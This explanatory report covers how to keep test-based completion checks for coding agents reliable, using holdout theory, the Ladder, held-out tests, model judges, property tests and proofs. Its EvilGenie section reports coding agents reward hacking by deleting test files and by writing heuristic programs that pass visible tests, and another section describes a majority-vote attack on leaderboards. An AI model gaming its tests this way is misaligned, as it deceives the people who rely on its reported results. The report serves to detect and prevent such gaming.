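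If the agent then learns how many tests its first candidate passed, it receives one of 201 possible scores, from 0 to 200. It could write a different program in response to each score, so there are up to 201 possible second candidates. The score might lead it to a bad program that happens to pass. To allow for this, the union bound adds up the risk for all 201, which gives 0.7 per cent. The third candidate depends on two scores, so there are up to 201 × 201 = 40,401 possibilities. The bound is then 140 per cent, which is useless because no probability exceeds 100 per cent.

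| What the agent learns each time | Possible second candidates | Possible third candidates | Bound on a bad third candidate passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it failed | 1 | 1 | 0.0035% |
| How many tests passed | 201 | 40,401 | None |
| Which tests passed | 2^200, about 10^60 | 2^400, about 10^120 | None |

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove the general rule: multiply the risk for a single fixed choice by the number of different messages the person or program could have received beforehand. The rule also shows how many tests would restore the guarantee. For *K* candidates, an error rate *e* and an accepted risk *d*, score feedback requires roughly

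*n* ≥ ((*K* − 1) × ln(*n* + 1) + ln(1/*d*)) / *e*

With ten candidates, an error rate of 5 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, this comes to about 1,400 tests, compared with about 140 if the agent learns only that it failed.

This is a worst-case analysis, and its count includes programs that no agent would write. An agent that has passed 143 tests will probably do much the same next as one that has passed 144, and its next program may well be correct. When the bound exceeds 1, this argument can no longer rule out a false pass, but one may still be unlikely.

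### The reusable holdout

Dwork's team designed a way to keep using the same hidden data without wearing it out. They wrote it for data analysts, but it translates to a coding loop as follows:

1. The team chooses a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget of warnings, such as ten.
2. The agent submits a program. A checker outside its reach works out the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.
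3. The checker adds a little random noise to the threshold and compares it with the difference between the two rates.
4. If the difference is below the threshold, the checker reports the visible pass rate, which the agent already knows.
5. If the difference is above the threshold, the checker reports the hidden pass rate with some noise added, and takes one warning off the budget.
6. When the budget runs out, the checker stops answering.

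A program that passes 97 per cent of the visible tests and 95 per cent of the hidden ones gets a reported score of 97. If it passes only 70 per cent of the hidden tests, it might get 71, which is the hidden score with noise added. The noise hides the effect of any single test, so the agent can't work out the answers to individual hidden tests by changing its program slightly and watching the score.

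If the hidden tests are chosen at random and there are enough of them, every answer is very likely to be close to the true pass rate until the budget runs out. Most answers reveal almost nothing about the hidden tests, and only warnings count against the budget, so the number of questions can be very large.

However, with the constants in the proof, 100 questions, ten warnings, a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence would require about 14 million hidden tests. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use, and they used much looser settings in their own experiment. They simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss, so no method could predict the label correctly more than half the time. The analyst combined up to 500 attributes that seemed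 related to the label in both sets. With 500, the result scored over 63 per cent on the hidden examples. When the analyst used the reusable holdout instead, the reported accuracy was correct to within the 4-point threshold.

The ordinary hidden set failed after one round of reuse because the analyst had checked thousands of attributes against it in that round. A report listing the result of every hidden test gives similarly detailed feedback.

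### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a simpler method for the public rankings in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions again and again:

1. The organiser chooses a step, such as 5 points.
2. The checker scores each submission on the hidden data.
3. If the score beats the best published score by more than 5 points, the checker publishes it, rounded to the nearest 5.
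4. Otherwise it publishes the old best score again, whether the new submission was slightly better or much worse.

Hidden scores of 61, 63, 58, 72 and 74 would appear as 60, 60, 60, 70 and 70. The published score can rise only about 20 times, which limits what an entrant can learn from it. Blum and Hardt prove that the published score stays close to the true score of the best submission so far, with an error that grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Their proof doesn't cover the scores of the other submissions. The number of tests is a problem here too, because accuracy to within 10 points over ten submissions would take tens of thousands of tests.

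They also showed that the worst case can occur on an ordinary leaderboard. Their attack submits random sets of yes-or-no answers, keeps the sets that score above half, and takes the majority answer to each question. Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority agrees with them more often still. An ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers scored the majority answers much too high, since they did no better than guessing on 8,000 other questions. The Ladder scored them only slightly too high. On 1,785 real submissions from the competition site Kaggle, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard, even though it hides small differences.

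A coding agent would find this attack harder because it may not even know the hidden inputs, whereas the entrants had the questions and lacked only the answers. The agent loses this disadvantage if its program can save the inputs it receives somewhere the agent can read. Running agents in parallel with separate feedback would also require more tests. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of tests the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so 16 such agents would need about 16 times as many tests as one agent.

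Both methods keep a score reliable by withholding detail that an agent needs to find a bug, so replacing the tests is probably better for most coding projects. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and demoting each one to ordinary development use after a round. The agent can then see every failure in the old set. The figure of 0.000035 applies again because the agent wrote its next program before anyone tested it on the new set. Each round requires 200 new tests.

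### Why reused test sets in machine learning held up

The theory suggests that years of tuning models against the same few public test sets should have caused serious problems in machine learning. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) tested this by collecting new pictures for a popular image-recognition test. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 per cent, but it fell less for newer models. If reuse had caused the drop, newer models should have suffered more, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found the same pattern on a larger collection. The models ranked in almost exactly the same order, and each one-point gain on the old pictures came with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. Accuracy probably dropped because the new pictures were slightly harder.

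*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle shows entrants their scores on one part of the test data throughout a competition and uses another part to decide the winner. The two scores usually agreed, and even among the best submissions the effect of any overfitting was typically under one percentage point of accuracy. In automated tuning, however, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that reusing validation data did at least some harm in about 40 per cent of runs.

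Several of the reasons for this good record don't carry over to coding loops. Machine-learning test sets typically have at least ten thousand examples, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), while a coding project may have a few hundred tests. The exceptions that Roelofs and colleagues found look more like software testing. One competition had only 90 public test examples, another had about 4,000 recordings from seven people, and in a third the organisers had not split the data at random. Like those recordings, two hundred tests of the same five features are less varied than their number suggests.

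Kaggle entrants also had a reason not to overfit, because the unseen part of the data decided the prize, whereas a coding loop ends when the tests pass. Entrants saw only one score per submission, while many loops report each failure. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect using the Ladder, but this doesn't apply to an agent that reads a list of failing tests.

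Other explanations of what limits overfitting from test reuse partly apply to coding agents. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that an attacker gains less when each question has many possible answers. This should protect tests of programs whose output could be almost anything, provided the test report doesn't print the expected output, but it does little for a test that only checks whether the program accepts a file. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points to the similarity between models, since a hundred similar models have far fewer than a hundred independent chances to score well by luck. Similarity also limits overfitting when an agent makes small edits, until it tries something very different, such as a lookup table.

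The record is therefore reassuring for a project that has thousands of random hidden tests and returns only a score, but it is weak evidence about a loop that reports every failure from a small suite.

### Held-out tests and model judges

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect whether a coding agent had gamed its tests. Agents received 154 hard programming puzzles, with most of the tests in a file they could read and edit. The first method held out a random 30 per cent of each puzzle's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. The second flagged any change to the test files, and in the third a language model judged the final code. A person then reviewed the flagged cases.

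The three agents, Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a total of 14 solutions that passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacking. Three were what the study calls heuristics, programs that often give the right answer without solving the problem, for example by returning 0 for every large input. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, so although the held-out tests correctly rejected all 14 solutions, failing one does not prove that an agent cheated.

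The held-out tests also missed some wrong programs. On the 145 puzzles with sound tests, Claude wrote six heuristic programs that passed the visible tests, and three of them also passed the held-out tests. File monitoring flagged only Gemini, which mostly deleted the test files after its code had passed, and its code was correct every time.

The judges did better on the same 145 puzzles. GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution by Codex or Claude and missed no known case of gaming, and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added very little to a good judge.

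That conclusion rests on 12 real cases. The reviewer also looked mainly at flagged solutions, so a solution that tricked every method would count as honest. The programs were short, and Gabor's team expects judges to have more trouble with large codebases.

Spotting gaming is also easier than judging whether code is correct. A table of stored answers is much easier to see than the missing link between two SQL features. Even the newest models did barely better than guessing in Cuadron and Gupta's test of finished code. A judge is therefore useful alongside held-out tests but a poor replacement for them.

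### Blind spots that both sets of tests share

The three heuristic programs passed because the puzzles' tests covered some kinds of input poorly. Splitting the tests at random can't fix this, because anything missing from the whole suite is also missing from both parts. If Carlini had held out half of the GCC torture suite, his compiler would have passed both halves and still accepted invalid programs.

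A misread specification has the same effect if one person writes both sets of tests. Some faults also break rules that nobody wrote down, as when a shop accepts the same voucher twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect, such as crashes.

Having someone else write the hidden tests helps, as does making them a different kind of test, which Zhao's team did by combining features. The project still needs random inputs to estimate how often the program fails.

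### Rules and reference programs

A *property-based test* checks each output against a rule that must hold for every input, so nobody has to work out the expected answers in advance. A generator supplies new random inputs each time the test runs. For the median of three numbers, the rule could be that the answer is one of the three, at least two of them are no larger than it, and at least two are no smaller. The wrong program with the extra branch fails on half of all orderings, so it would have less than one chance in a thousand of passing on ten random inputs.

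Using fresh inputs each round also solves the feedback problem. Even if the agent reads every failure in full, it can't tailor its code to the next round's inputs, so each candidate is tested on inputs that had no influence on it.

The weakness is in the check's rule. Gabor's team retell a story in which GenProg had to repair a sorting program. The check tested only whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. The rule should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

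A checker doesn't need a rule if it has a *reference program*, a trusted program whose outputs it can compare with the new program's on the same inputs. In Andrews and Zhang's *Formalizing CPython* (2026), agents rewrote functions from CPython, the standard version of Python, in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Before anyone attempted a proof, a program compared each Lean version with the original on tens of thousands of inputs. A second agent then had to judge the work sound, and it had accepted 4,071 functions by November 2026.

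This works well for translating or replacing existing software, but it copies the original's mistakes. The same project produced 418 bug reports about Python itself, and a copy that matched Python perfectly would reproduce those bugs.

### Proofs as completion checks

A machine-checked proof shows that a program has a stated property for every input. Someone states the property in a formal language, the agent writes the proof, and a small, trusted program checks each step. Adding special cases for known inputs doesn't help the agent pass, and feedback doesn't make the check less reliable, because there is no sample of tests to fit.

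Until recently such proofs took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to try to make it crash. The team converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input could cause a failure (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026).

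EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one kind of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program will exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but it may still give wrong answers. A decompression program that always returned an empty file would never crash, much like the GenProg patches that removed the feature a failing test exercised. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard, which is a much stronger guarantee about what the code does.

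A proof rules out false passes only for the stated property. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that because proofs are easier to produce, the hard part is now choosing the right specification and model. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is also optimistic about the technique but is not reassured by the label "formally verified", because systems with that label can still have bugs.

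If the agent also writes the specification, it can make mistakes there that a proof checker will accept. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three questions: whether the checker accepts the proof, whether the proof refers to the specification at all, and whether the specification captures what people wanted. A rule defined as "always true" can satisfy the first two while requiring nothing of the code. In a subtler example from *VERINA* (2025), a model required *k* to be less than the number of distinct items, when *k* could also equal that number. A proof under that condition would not cover the case where they are equal. In a loop, the specification therefore needs the same protection as the tests, and a person should read it.

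### A protocol for one project

Suppose a team wants an agent to write a program that compresses and decompresses files in the gzip format. A published standard describes the format, and an established gzip program can serve as a reference.

1. One person writes the visible tests from the standard. The team takes 600 random files from those its users compress and splits them into three hidden batches of 200. A second person, who hasn't seen the visible tests, adds damaged and unusual files to each batch. The experiments with student programs and SWE-bench support choosing tests for what they can expose, but they did not test the use of two authors.
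2. The team makes the visible tests read-only and keeps the hidden batches on another machine. This has good experimental support, since Thaman's restrictions on files and graders removed most exploits.
3. In each round, the checker runs the visible tests and 1,000 newly generated files. Each file must survive compression and decompression, and the new program and the reference must be able to open each other's output. Their compressed files need not be identical, because the standard allows many encodings. The agent sees every failure. Probability theory supports the use of fresh files, but none of the experiments on coding agents described here compared them with a fixed set.
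4. The loop has a limit on rounds, and the agent may stop early by reporting a faulty test. Experiments support both measures, though the best limit will differ between projects.
5. A separate model reads the finished code for stored answers and special cases. *EvilGenie* supports this for short programs only.
6. The team runs the first hidden batch once. If the program fails, the batch joins the visible tests, the loop resumes, and the next solution faces the second batch. The third batch only measures the final program. If the second batch also leads to a rejection, the team collects more files. This step rests on theory and on practice in machine learning.
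7. If strangers will send files to the program, the agent also proves that no file up to a fixed size can crash it. The work on 123 libraries shows that this is feasible, but the proof adds nothing about whether files come back intact.
8. Someone reads the code before release. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many passing patches for reasons no test would catch.

A program that corrupts one file in a hundred has a 13 per cent chance of passing a hidden batch of 200, but only about a 0.004 per cent chance of passing 1,000 generated files. The generated files are therefore the stronger check if they resemble real ones, and the hidden batches are there in case they don't.
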